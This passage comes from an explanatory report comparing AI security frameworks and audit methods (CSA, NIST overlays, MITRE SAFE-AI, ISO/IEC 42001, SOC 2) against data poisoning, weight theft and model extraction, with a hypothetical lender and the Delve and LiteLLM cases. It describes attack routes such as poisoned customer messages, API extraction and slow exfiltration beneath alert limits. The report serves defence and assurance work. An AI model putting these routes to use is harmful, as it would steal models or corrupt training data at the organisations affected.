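Access controls, encryption and source validation would probably not have stopped the poisoned messages that came through the lender's contact form in June. That leaves the quality checks and monitoring to catch them, and CSA gives no detection rate for either. The steps mention few documents apart from the incident plan, so the auditor has to decide what evidence would show that the other steps were carried out. The results of a poisoning test under AIS-05 would help.

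**DSP-23 (data integrity check)** requires the organisation to validate its training data regularly, keep versions of each dataset and prevent unauthorised changes. The auditor looks for traceable sources, a log of changes, version control and a working procedure for integrity problems. None of the steps mentions a cryptographic hash, so a provider that kept dated folders could claim to have versions, even though anyone with access could change an old folder unnoticed.

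The auditor checks access controls, encryption and automated monitoring under all three controls, so one set of evidence can support three passes. Three passed controls on training data therefore may not give a client three independent defences.

### The model security domain

The model security domain covers model integrity, protection of the weights and the security of the running model, according to CSA's presentation as reported in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). The article lists the domain among the additions in version 1.1, but Bregkou says it was already in version 1.0. The table summarises the domain's 13 controls for a model provider. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and a model card is a short description of a model's purpose, limits and performance.

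| Control | What the organisation must do | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training pipeline security | Secure the pipeline and respond to new threats | Approved procedures, code reviews, interviews |
| MDS-02 Model artifact scanning | Scan model files throughout the lifecycle and at each handover | Scanner settings, reports, completed fixes |
| MDS-03 Model documentation | Document models and keep the documents current | A sample of model cards, approvals, version history |
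| MDS-04 Documentation requirements | Set minimum contents for the documents | Standard attributes, annual validation of the data |
| MDS-05 Documentation validation | Check that the documents match the current model | Test scope, criteria and results |
| MDS-06 Adversarial attack analysis | Assess the threats to each model | Ranked threats, including poisoning and extraction; simulated attacks |
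| MDS-07 Model hardening | Reduce the threats found in the analysis | Tests of the defences, approved losses in performance |
| MDS-08 Model integrity checks | Compare hashes of checkpoints | Original hashes for all versions, secure storage for them, annual comparisons |
| MDS-09 Model signing | Sign models and verify the signatures | Signed versions and checkpoints, protection of private keys |
| MDS-10 Continuous monitoring | Watch for sudden changes in performance | Baselines, thresholds, alerts, investigations |
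| MDS-11 Model failure | Prepare for failures of the model or its servers | Backup arrangements and tests |
| MDS-12 Open model risk assessment | Review the risks of open models | Known weaknesses, mitigations, guidance for users |
| MDS-13 Secure model format | Save models in secure file formats | Documented formats, checks on loading and conversion |

None of the 13 controls requires the auditor to list who can copy the weights. Evidence of protection against weight theft has to come from other controls in the matrix, such as the access logs in LOG-07 and the alerts in LOG-03. CSA gives model exfiltration as an example of what the LOG-03 alerts should cover. UEM-11 adds rules on staff computers and servers to stop people from moving model files out.

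The API has its own control, AIS-08. CSA's guidance for model providers includes measures against model theft but doesn't specify them. CSA names rate limiting only in its guidance for application providers, as protection against abuse and overload, though model providers have more to lose from extraction.

MDS-06 and MDS-07 come closest to testing whether a defence works. A provider ranks the attacks on each model, simulates the most serious ones and shows that its defences reduce them. Because the provider does the ranking itself, it would have little to prove under MDS-07 if it rated model extraction as unlikely. The auditor therefore needs to question the ranking before accepting the results.

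MDS-02 similarly lets the provider choose its tools, because CSA asks only that they be appropriate. Many scanners look for hidden code that some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run when someone opens a model. Finding a backdoor in the weights takes a different tool, such as Microsoft's scanner, so a provider might pass MDS-02 without looking for backdoors.

The integrity controls are more specific. MDS-08 calls for comparing hashes at least once a year or after the model changes hands. The lender replaces its model every quarter, so an annual check of the live model would examine only one of the year's four models. MDS-09 is stricter and requires the organisation to verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or a system loads it from storage. If an intruder replaced the lender's weights file after deployment, this check would detect the change at the next restart.

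However, the steps for model providers mention verification only before deployment or distribution, while those for application providers also cover loading during operation. An auditor who followed the model provider's list without rereading the control could pass a lender that never checks signatures on restart.

### Pass marks and judgement

Most of the firm numbers in CSA's matrix set how often something must be done. An organisation must review its logging scope at least annually, and under TVM-08 the auditor checks that a model provider looks for vulnerabilities at least monthly. Two auditors with the same dated records should agree on whether the organisation met either deadline.

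They should also agree when a step covers every item. If the auditor must verify signatures on all model versions and finds one unsigned, the provider has failed that step. Some terms that seem vague also have settled meanings. A "strong" hash can be SHA-256 but not MD5, an old method for which researchers can create different files with the same hash.

Auditors are less likely to agree on whether data checks are systematic, scanning tools are appropriate or defences are effective. Under MDS-10, the provider sets its own monitoring thresholds and the auditor assesses them. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures, which is sensible because attacks change within months. An auditor who does so should write the criterion beside the finding, for example "the check caught 83 of 100 planted messages; we required 80". The client can then dispute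 the threshold, which would be impossible if the auditor reported only that the check was effective.

Some steps in the guidance need correction before anyone can apply them. The MDS-13 guidance for model providers describes the responsibilities of an orchestrated service provider. The MDS-03 guidance for application providers repeats the signature checks from MDS-09 and contains no steps on documentation. Auditors have to devise their own tests for these controls, and the tests may vary between firms.

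### The questionnaire and the STAR programme

CSA also turns the matrix into a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, with 320 questions that organisations answer about their own services. They can post the result in a public registry through STAR for AI, CSA's assurance programme. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the programme's levels, of which only Level 2 involves an outside assessor.

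| Listing | Basis | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The organisation's own answers | None |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted badge | The same answers, with a passing automated score | None |
| Level 2 certification | An audit based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or both, plus validated answers | Certification body |
| Level 2 attestation | A SOC 2 examination extended to the matrix, plus validated answers | Assessment firm |

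ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, and SOC 2 is a type of attestation report on a service provider's controls.

Valid-AI-ted is an AI system that scores the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) says the badge shows that a self-assessment meets its benchmarks, which include completeness. The system can detect that the lender gave a vague answer about poisoning, but a confident false answer may score well. In the version for ordinary cloud services, CSA members can submit as often as they like and non-members can resubmit ten times, according to CSA's *Valid-AI-ted*. This encourages organisations to improve their answers even if they don't improve their controls.

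Level 2 has changed since its launch on 20 November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists its original components as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside body audited the management system, but apparently only software assessed the answers about the matrix. In March 2026, CSA published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, under which certification bodies assess organisations against the matrix as part of the ISO audit.

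By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits five, so the extra work is substantial. A client comparing two Level 2 listings should therefore check when each assessment took place and whether the assessor tested the controls in the matrix.

Certification bodies also score groups of controls with a maturity model, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes as a way to evaluate how effectively organisations implement and manage those controls. A data check that managers review and improve could score higher than one that a single engineer runs when there is time. The client would still need the test results to learn how many poisoned messages either check catches.

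## NIST's SP 800-53 control overlays

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, for AI, whereas CSA built a separate matrix. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families, each with a two-letter code such as AC for access control. An enhancement adds to a base control and is numbered in brackets, so SC-07(10) is the tenth enhancement to SC-07, which protects a system's boundary.

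No organisation implements the whole catalogue. An agency rates the harm that a security failure in a system could cause as low, moderate or high, then starts from the matching list of controls in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. An overlay adjusts such a list for one kind of system. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that an overlay can add, modify or remove controls.

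### What an overlay can change

Every control has a requirement and a discussion, and many also have parameters. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* reproduces one control from the catalogue. The control requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests. The test frequency is a parameter, a blank that the organisation fills in. The discussion suggests techniques such as disconnecting unneeded network interfaces and analysing traffic for unusual volumes.

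Large organisations often set the parameters for SP 800-53 controls centrally. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025), for example, combines the controls with the department's own values.

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can change all of these parts. For the hypothetical lender, it could add "including model weights" to SC-07(10)'s requirement and set the test frequency to "at least quarterly", and an assessor would then have to test for both. It could also mention in the discussion that clients might copy a model through its API, but that would only be advice.

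### A draft that has not appeared

NIST's method starts from the attacks in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues. For each attack, NIST looks for controls that might reduce the risk, marks those that an organisation should already have, and tailors them to a use case. NIST (2026) applied the method to predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, in an annotated outline for a workshop on 14 January.

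The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and that the base control is in place wherever the overlay selects only an enhancement. The lender is a private company and may have done neither, in which case the overlay would add to controls that the lender does not have. NIST intends to revisit the assumption about the baseline.

In one of the outline's two use cases, an employer uses a model to screen job applications and updates it after interviews and hires. As at the lender, outsiders write text that may later influence the model. NIST's proposed controls include SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The employer can require a file format, but it can't limit applications to people it already trusts.

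The lender's fraud flag also fits this overlay, since NIST's examples of predictive AI include credit underwriting. The lender's drafted replies fall under a planned volume on generative AI. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays when they use several kinds of AI.

NIST plans to publish an overview of the method, IR 8605, followed by volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it set a target of April to June 2026 for the overview and the predictive AI volume. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. Nobody can yet claim to comply with the overlay, and its wording may change before NIST finishes the series, which it hopes to do in 2027.

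NIST also renamed the project in the October update. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed its earlier documents. The new abbreviation is awkward because SI is already the catalogue's code for system and information integrity, the family that includes SI-10(05).

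The overlays grew out of feedback at a workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The profile, which NIST has issued in draft as IR 8596, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes the profile as more strategic and the overlays as focused on implementation. The lender might use the profile to decide that protecting its training data is a priority, then use an overlay to choose the controls.

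### Attack identifiers that don't match

The outline contains text for 11 controls and lists the identifiers of the attacks each control is meant to address. In the table, ".031" stands for NISTAML.031.

| Control | In moderate baseline | Attacks linked to it | Mismatch with the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least privilege | Yes | Model poisoning (.011), data poisoning (.013) | Opens with who may use the model, but has no identifier for theft |
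| CM-02 Baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | None obvious |
| CM-04 Impact analyses | Yes | Evasion (.022) | Concerns the organisation's own changes, not an attacker's inputs |
| RA-05 Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | Concerns software and model files, not the contents of training data |
| SA-11(02) Threat modelling | No | Data poisoning (.013), evasion (.022), supply chain attacks (.05, .051) | Covers threats in general, but has no identifier for extraction |
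| SA-15(01) Quality metrics | No | Evasion (.022) | Also covers trust in the training data |
| SA-15(08) Reuse of threat information | No | Evasion (.022) | Covers threats in general |
| SC-05(03) Detection of denial of service | No | Model extraction (.031) | Mostly concerns corrupted data and overload |
| SC-07(10) Prevention of exfiltration | No | Privacy compromises (.03), model extraction (.031), attacks that reveal training data (.032 to .034) | Identifiers fit, but the quotation concerns generative AI |
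| SI-03(08) Detection of unauthorised commands | No | Model poisoning (.026) | Also concerns leaks of information about the model |
| SI-04(02) Real-time monitoring | Yes | Model extraction (.031) | Also names poisoning and evasion |

NIST's mapping of AC-06 is the mismatch most likely to mislead an organisation worried about theft. AC-06 limits who can read the weights, which is the most direct protection against weight theft. But the taxonomy has no identifier for weight theft, and NIST links AC-06 only to poisoning. A search of the outline for .031 would return SC-05(03), SC-07(10) and SI-04(02), but not AC-06. A search for .013 (data poisoning) would return only AC-06 and SA-11(02), and .023 (backdoor poisoning) does not appear in the outline.

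For SC-07(10), NIST's outline quotes a sentence from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues about extraction working better when an attacker has "seeded" the model with specific information. The sentence comes from a section on attacks through prompts in the generative AI chapter, where seeding presumably means supplying a detailed prompt. The outline treats seeding as introducing data into the model, which is closer to poisoning, so an assessor who followed it might test the wrong thing.

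These may be mistakes in an early draft. NIST presents the 11 controls as illustrative examples and asked for comments on them. In June 2025, NIST also reported an error on the page where Vassilev and colleagues' index of identifiers begins. Auditors who cite an identifier should therefore include the attack's name.

### Advice in place of requirements

All 11 controls have new discussion text. NIST changed no requirement, and it set a parameter only for RA-05.

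The discussion of AC-06 usefully suggests giving the training pipeline, the live service and the monitoring software separate identities, and limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The lender's live service needs to read the weights but not to change the training data. The program behind the contact form needs to add messages but not to edit their fraud labels. An auditor could check both restrictions from a list of permissions.

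The requirement itself is to allow only the access that people and processes need for their assigned tasks. If one shared account runs all the lender's programs, an assessor who has read the new discussion would ask why they share it, but one who works only from the requirement might accept that the account needs every permission it has.

SI-04(02) requires automated tools that support near real-time analysis of events. The control is in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that meets NIST's assumption already has such tools, perhaps to watch its servers for malware. In the new discussion, NIST expects these tools to track activity on all datasets, identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, and detect unusual responses that may indicate extraction. Without a log of accepted requests, the lender's tools could detect little extraction, but the lender could still pass SI-04(02) on the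 requirement text, as it would have without the overlay.

The parameter for RA-05 gives an assessor more to check. An organisation has to scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at risk-based intervals it chooses. The lender deploys a new model every quarter, so the assessor can expect at least four scan reports a year and compare their dates with the deployments. They could still disagree about whether a smaller change is "significant". NIST also doesn't specify what a scan must look for, so a tool that only finds outdated software libraries might be enough.

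A parameter would matter even more for SR-04, on provenance, one of 48 further controls that the outline lists without any text. In the catalogue, SR-04 requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for whichever systems, components and associated data it specifies. The lender could specify the downloaded model and its software libraries but leave out its customers' messages. If NIST set the parameter to "all data used for training or fine-tuning", an assessor could fail a lender that kept no provenance records for the messages. SI-07, on integrity, is in the same list and would be a natural place for requirements on hashes and signatures.

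NIST has reasons not to rewrite the requirements. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and want assessors to reuse their existing procedures. Each rewritten requirement would need a new procedure. Selecting a control also has an effect without any edits, because six of the 11 controls are outside the moderate baseline and many organisations that adopted the overlay would be implementing them for the first time. But the same presentation lists guidelines "that can be consistently assessed" among the needs the project should meet, and two assessors may give the same advice very different weight.

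### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide for assessors, breaks each control into statements that an assessor must confirm. For SC-07(10), the first is that the organisation has defined how often it conducts exfiltration tests, as ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows. The others, which follow from the requirement, are that the organisation prevents exfiltration and conducts the tests at that frequency. *SC-7.10* also places the control in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, so some cloud providers already undergo this assessment.

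The guide gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and records; interviewing people; and testing, which means operating something under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. Suppose the lender promises a test every three months, and its model has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights file is 16 gigabytes.

- **Examine.** The assessor reads the firewall rules, the alert settings and the reports of the past year's exfiltration tests. Two of the reports are five months apart, so the lender has not kept to its own frequency.
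- **Interview.** The infrastructure lead describes how new weights move from the training servers to the live ones. An engineer adds that during an outage in March the team moved them through an outside storage account, which appears in none of the documents.
- **Test.** The assessor puts a 16-gigabyte file of random data on a server and tries to upload it to an outside address. The firewall blocks the transfer and an alert appears. The assessor then sends 180 megabytes a day for three days, and nothing happens. At that rate, a thief could copy the whole file in 89 days.

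The assessor would record the control as "other than satisfied", the guide's term for a failed finding, and the lender would have specific faults to correct. An ordinary assessment can therefore produce good evidence about weight theft. However, NIST applies SC-07(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, where it suggests that ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration. The lender's training servers also hold copies of the weights, so the assessor should repeat the test there.

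Extraction is harder to fit into the three statements. A client that collects 4,900 two-kilobyte answers a day receives less than 10 megabytes, all of which the API is supposed to send. NIST evidently wants the control to cover this, because it refers to exfiltration through use of the application and links the control to .031. But an assessor can't tell from "prevent the exfiltration of information" whether answers that a client has paid for count. If the lender corrected its firewall and its testing schedule, the assessor could find the control satisfied without querying the model.

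NIST could close this gap by adding a sentence to the requirement, for instance one requiring an organisation to run an extraction test before each new model goes into service. SP 800-53A would then need a matching statement, and the assessor would have a test result to examine.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, mapped AI threats to SP 800-53 before NIST began its project. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. It divides a system into its environment, platform, models and data, and lists the relevant controls for each part under each threat. The threats come largely from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

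MITRE lists 15 controls under "model exposure", which covers both weight theft and extraction. They include none of the three that NIST's outline links to extraction. Five of the 15 are on NIST's list of controls still to develop, and NIST may have left out others because it assumes that the moderate baseline covers them. MITRE also includes SI-20 (tainting), which is not in NIST's outline. Tainting means planting data that can later reveal whether someone has taken information, which is similar to fingerprinting a model.

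The two mappings also list different controls for poisoning. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues at MITRE name one control, SR-03 on supply chain processes, whereas Pillitteri and Vassilev gave 11 in an example that they marked as incomplete. For data poisoning, Kressel and colleagues name six, including SI-10 on checking inputs. They recommend SR-04 for platforms and models from suppliers, but not for data. An organisation that used only one mapping would probably miss some controls that the other team considered important.

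Unlike NIST's outline, SAFE-AI also describes the risk that remains after an organisation has applied the controls. Kressel and colleagues warn that access controls can't eliminate the danger from insiders, that even vigilant monitoring may miss poisoning, and that a model may reveal sensitive information about itself during routine, authorised use. An auditor could include these warnings in a report alongside the controls that passed.

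For each control, MITRE's SAFE-AI provides questions for assessors to ask system owners, grouped by the part of the system they concern. These should help an assessor who knows federal security but not machine learning. They strengthen only interviews, one of the three assessment methods, because SAFE-AI doesn't change the requirements for assessment and reporting, and assessors still have to devise the tests themselves.

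## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

An organisation that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, starts from its own risks rather than from a list of controls such as NIST's catalogue. It has to set up a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it finds risks, decides what to do about them and checks the results. A certification body then audits that system. The certificate is good evidence that the system exists within a stated scope, but weak evidence that the chosen controls would prevent model theft or data poisoning.

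The scope of a certificate can determine whether the audit covers either threat. If the hypothetical lender certified only "the operation of the message-sorting API", the audit could exclude its quarterly fine-tuning, along with the training data and the copies of the weights on the training servers. An auditor ought to object, because the training determines what the API returns, but a client can find out whether training was included only by reading the scope. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. Over those three years, the lender would put about 12 new models into service.

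### From a risk to a statement of applicability

In the standard's final draft, which NIST compared with its own AI risk framework, clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment and clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses its own scoring method. The lender might rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiply them, and treat every risk that scores 10 or more.

| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Decision |
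|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights | 3 | 4 | 12 | Treat |
| Customers' messages poison the training data | 3 | 4 | 12 | Treat |
| A client extracts the model through the API | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accept |

The lender then chooses controls for the first two risks and compares them with the standard's Annex A to see whether it has overlooked any. Annex A has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide by the consultancy RiskProfs. An organisation can leave some out if it justifies the exclusion, and it records its choices in a statement of applicability. Management must also accept the remaining risks, which at the lender include extraction.

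An auditor can easily check that the lender followed its own method and that a manager signed for the accepted risk. The likelihood rating is harder to challenge. If the lender had rated the likelihood of extraction 3 instead of 2, the risk would have scored 12 and needed treatment. The lender's gateway log would not show an extraction attempt that stayed under the limits, so never having seen one is weak evidence for the lower rating. The auditor should ask what evidence supports the rating, and could reasonably record a finding if there is none.

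### What Annex A requires

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* reproduces the wording of four data controls from Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. These four and two others on running the system are the Annex A controls that come closest to addressing poisoning and theft.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define what the running system needs, including performance monitoring | May reveal a general decline caused by poisoning |
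| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, which must at least cover the system in use | May record extraction queries |
| A.7.3 Acquisition of data | Document how it acquires and selects data | Identifies open routes such as the contact form |
| A.7.4 Quality of data | Set quality requirements and ensure that the data meet them | Can include limits and checks against poisoning |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Define a process for recording provenance throughout the life of the data and the system | Helps to trace related messages once one proves to be poisoned |
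| A.7.6 Data preparation | Document its preparation methods and the criteria for choosing them | Can include filtering |

None of the six requirements mentions data poisoning or model theft. The standard's Annex B only recommends ways to apply the controls, so an auditor can't fail an organisation merely for handling a threat differently.

A.7.4 gives an auditor the most to check, because an organisation has to meet whatever quality requirements it writes. If the lender requires only that messages be complete and legible, a carefully written poisoned message will meet the requirement. The lender could instead limit each sender to 0.1% of a quarter's messages, which the auditor could check by counting. In a dataset of 100,000 messages, the limit would be 100 per sender, so an attacker would need at least three accounts to plant 250 poisoned messages.

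The control on event logs requires logging only while the system is in use. The lender could therefore choose not to log its training servers, and an employee could steal a copy of the weights from them without leaving a record.

Paperwork can also differ from practice. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a software vendor's guide, lists deployment approval records, test reports and event logs as typical evidence for the life-cycle controls. It describes a common gap where the approval exists on paper but the deployment tools don't enforce it. An auditor can test for this by asking an engineer to try to deploy a harmless test model without an approval.

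### Weights under ISO/IEC 27001

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has no control on who may copy a weights file. An organisation needs ISO/IEC 27001 for that. This general information security standard follows the same sequence of risk assessment, chosen controls and statement of applicability. Its controls include an inventory of information and other assets, access restrictions, logging, and prevention of data leaks. They don't mention model weights specifically, but they apply to a weights file as they do to a customer database, because it is information the organisation wants to keep confidential.

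In practice, a file gets this protection only if someone lists it in the inventory. The lender's inventory might have one entry for "the model", with the live server as its location. The named owner would then review access to that server and could overlook the training servers and backups. Weights files are large, which makes unlisted copies easier for an auditor to find. The lender's file is 16 gigabytes, so searching all the lender's storage for files above 10 gigabytes should produce a short list to compare with the inventory.

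Like other access controls, these do little against extraction by paying clients or poisoning through customers' messages.

A client that receives both an ISO/IEC 27001 and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should compare their scopes. The first might cover the lender's offices and customer database, while the second covers the model. In that case, neither audit had to examine who can copy the model's weights.

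### ISO/IEC 27090 and the rules for auditors

ISO/IEC (2026) published a separate standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It aims to help organisations understand the consequences of such threats. ISO27001security, a practitioners' website, says work on the standard began in 2022 and describes a draft with about a page on each threat, covering its consequences, how to detect it and how to reduce it. Model stealing is one of the threats in the draft.

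The standard only offers guidance, so an organisation can't be certified against it. It will probably be most useful in the risk assessment. If the final text kept the draft's entry on model stealing, an auditor can cite an international standard when asking the lender why it rated extraction as unlikely.

An auditor who has never heard of model extraction won't ask about it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI, the UK's standards body, says specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new (*BS ISO/IEC 42006*, 2025).

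ISO/IEC (2025) has sections on conflicts of interest, technical competence, the choice of audit team, surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Its binding annex on audit time should make it harder for a certification body to win customers by offering unusually short audits. But even a competent auditor with enough time still has to assess the lender against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no detection rate for poisoning and no limit on queries.

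European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The Slovenian body, SIST (2026), lists its edition as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. However, adoption alone does not make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 attestation reports. Every report covers security, and the organisation can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

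The criteria describe what an organisation's controls should achieve, such as keeping unauthorised people out of its systems. Management chooses the controls and writes a description of them, the service and the systems behind it. The auditor gives an opinion on the controls and on whether that description is fair.

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or 12 months. LLM Gateway, which routes requests to language models, makes this distinction in the announcement of its own Type 2 report. For the lender, a Type 1 report dated 30 June could correctly describe a training data review that nobody had yet carried out.

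When an auditor testing controls for a Type 2 report finds that one didn't work as described, the auditor lists an exception. One exception doesn't necessarily lead to an adverse opinion, because the auditor may conclude that other controls compensated for it. A client therefore has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

The lender's report might assume that clients keep their API keys secret and ask the lender to cancel a key when the employee who used it leaves. A thief could steal a key from a careless client and use it to harvest answers even if every control in the lender's report worked. The report may also exclude the lender's cloud provider. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers to check whether the systems they depend on are in scope or "carved out", when the testing took place and what has changed since. A report on a period that ended in June does not cover models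 the lender trained later in the year.

### Two sample controls

A control on access to the weights might read:

> The storage system lets an account read model weights only if the infrastructure lead has approved a ticket with a reason and an end date within 90 days. The system removes access on that date. This applies to live, training and backup storage.

The auditor would take the storage system's full list of accounts that had access during the period and match it to the tickets. If 14 accounts had access but only 13 had tickets, because an engineer had added a contractor by hand, the report would list one exception and management's response. The client could then ask whether the contractor had copied anything, which the storage log might show.

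The control on training data needs to connect the approval to the data that the lender actually uses:

> Before each fine-tuning run, the data lead reviews the dataset's sources, the number of messages from each sender and the results of the poisoning checks, then approves or rejects the dataset in a ticket. The training system starts the run only if an approved ticket contains the dataset's hash.

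To test this control, the auditor would list every training job and compare the hashes. The auditor could also submit a dataset with no approval and confirm that the job doesn't start. These tests would show that the data lead approved the dataset, but not that they could recognise a poisoned message.

The first control supports the SOC 2 criteria on access, and the second supports those on managing changes. With these and ordinary security controls, the lender could receive a clean opinion without any control on extraction, because the access criteria concern unauthorised users and a client with a valid key is authorised. The criteria also require a risk assessment, so a knowledgeable auditor could ask about extraction. But if management had rated extraction a minor risk, management's description might contain no control against it, and the auditor would have nothing to test and no exception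 to report.

The client would have to notice the omission in a document that may list a hundred other controls. It could ask the lender to add its daily request limits to the description, and the auditor would then test them in the next period.

### The allegations against Delve

The reliability of an auditor's tests depends on the evidence behind them. Some companies prepare for audits with compliance-automation software, which supplies template policies, collects settings from their systems and organises the results for the auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous author or group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a US start-up that supplies this software, of fraud.

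*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that DeepDelver claimed Delve generated fake compliance reports and used "US-based auditors" that were shells for dubious foreign certification firms. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver relied on a leaked internal spreadsheet and alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports examined were nearly identical.

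Delve denies the allegations. According to The American Bazaar, Delve says that it doesn't issue the reports, that customers choose their own auditor and that templates are not fake evidence. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech reports that on 3 April Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

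Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because two companies that adopt the same template can honestly publish the same description of an access review. Their test results should still differ, since they have different staff, numbers of accounts and mistakes. Identical exceptions, or no exceptions at hundreds of companies, would be much harder to explain with templates.

### LiteLLM's two compromises

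Delve's customers included LiteLLM, whose software passes an organisation's requests to language models from many providers. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* says Delve was responsible for LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. On 24 March 2026, while the allegations were circulating, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that harvested login credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner, Trivy, and says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes.

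The attack doesn't show that Delve's evidence was false. An honest auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM ran a security scanner on its code, and might even have counted that in LiteLLM's favour, without discovering that someone had tampered with the scanner.

Six days later, the company's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would repeat both certifications with another compliance platform, Vanta, and look for independent auditors. On 8 September, LiteLLM (2026) announced its updated SOC 2 Type 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* and said that an independent auditor had validated the work.

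On 21 October, 43 days after that announcement, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. LiteLLM acknowledges that the measures it took after March did not prevent this. The September report could still have been fully accurate, because a Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended. The signature didn't protect customers either, because the attacker had compromised the pipeline that produced it. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to an identity. There is no longer a stored key to steal, but a compromised pipeline could presumably still sign under its own identity.

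A compromise like this could lead to model theft at a customer. If the lender had installed the malicious version on a server that held credentials for its weights storage, the attacker could have used those credentials to copy the model. The lender's access log would show an approved account reading the weights file.

### Checking automated evidence

Automated collection can produce better evidence than manual collection, because a program that reads storage permissions every day covers the whole audit period, while two screenshots show only two moments. But the program checks only the accounts connected to it. If the lender rented training servers from a second cloud provider and never connected them, its dashboard could show every control as passed even though any engineer could copy the weights from those servers.

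Templates can also spread an omission. If a platform's standard list of controls doesn't cover extraction, every customer that accepts the list unchanged will probably have the same gap, and each customer's auditor may still find that the evidence matches the list.

A client can catch some false or careless evidence with simple arithmetic. The lender fine-tunes its model four times a year, so a report that recorded a sample of 25 approved quarterly datasets would be wrong. The client can also check who signed the report. TechInformed cites AICPA's position that accountants who provide attestation should be independent in fact and in appearance, so a client has reason to ask whether the software supplier chose the auditor and who paid for the audit.

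Skipping these checks can be expensive. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it. The lender's own auditor can look into the lender's checks, because SOC 2 criterion CC 9.2 concerns how an organisation manages its suppliers. The auditor could ask which supplier reports the lender received during the year, who read them and what they did about the exceptions.

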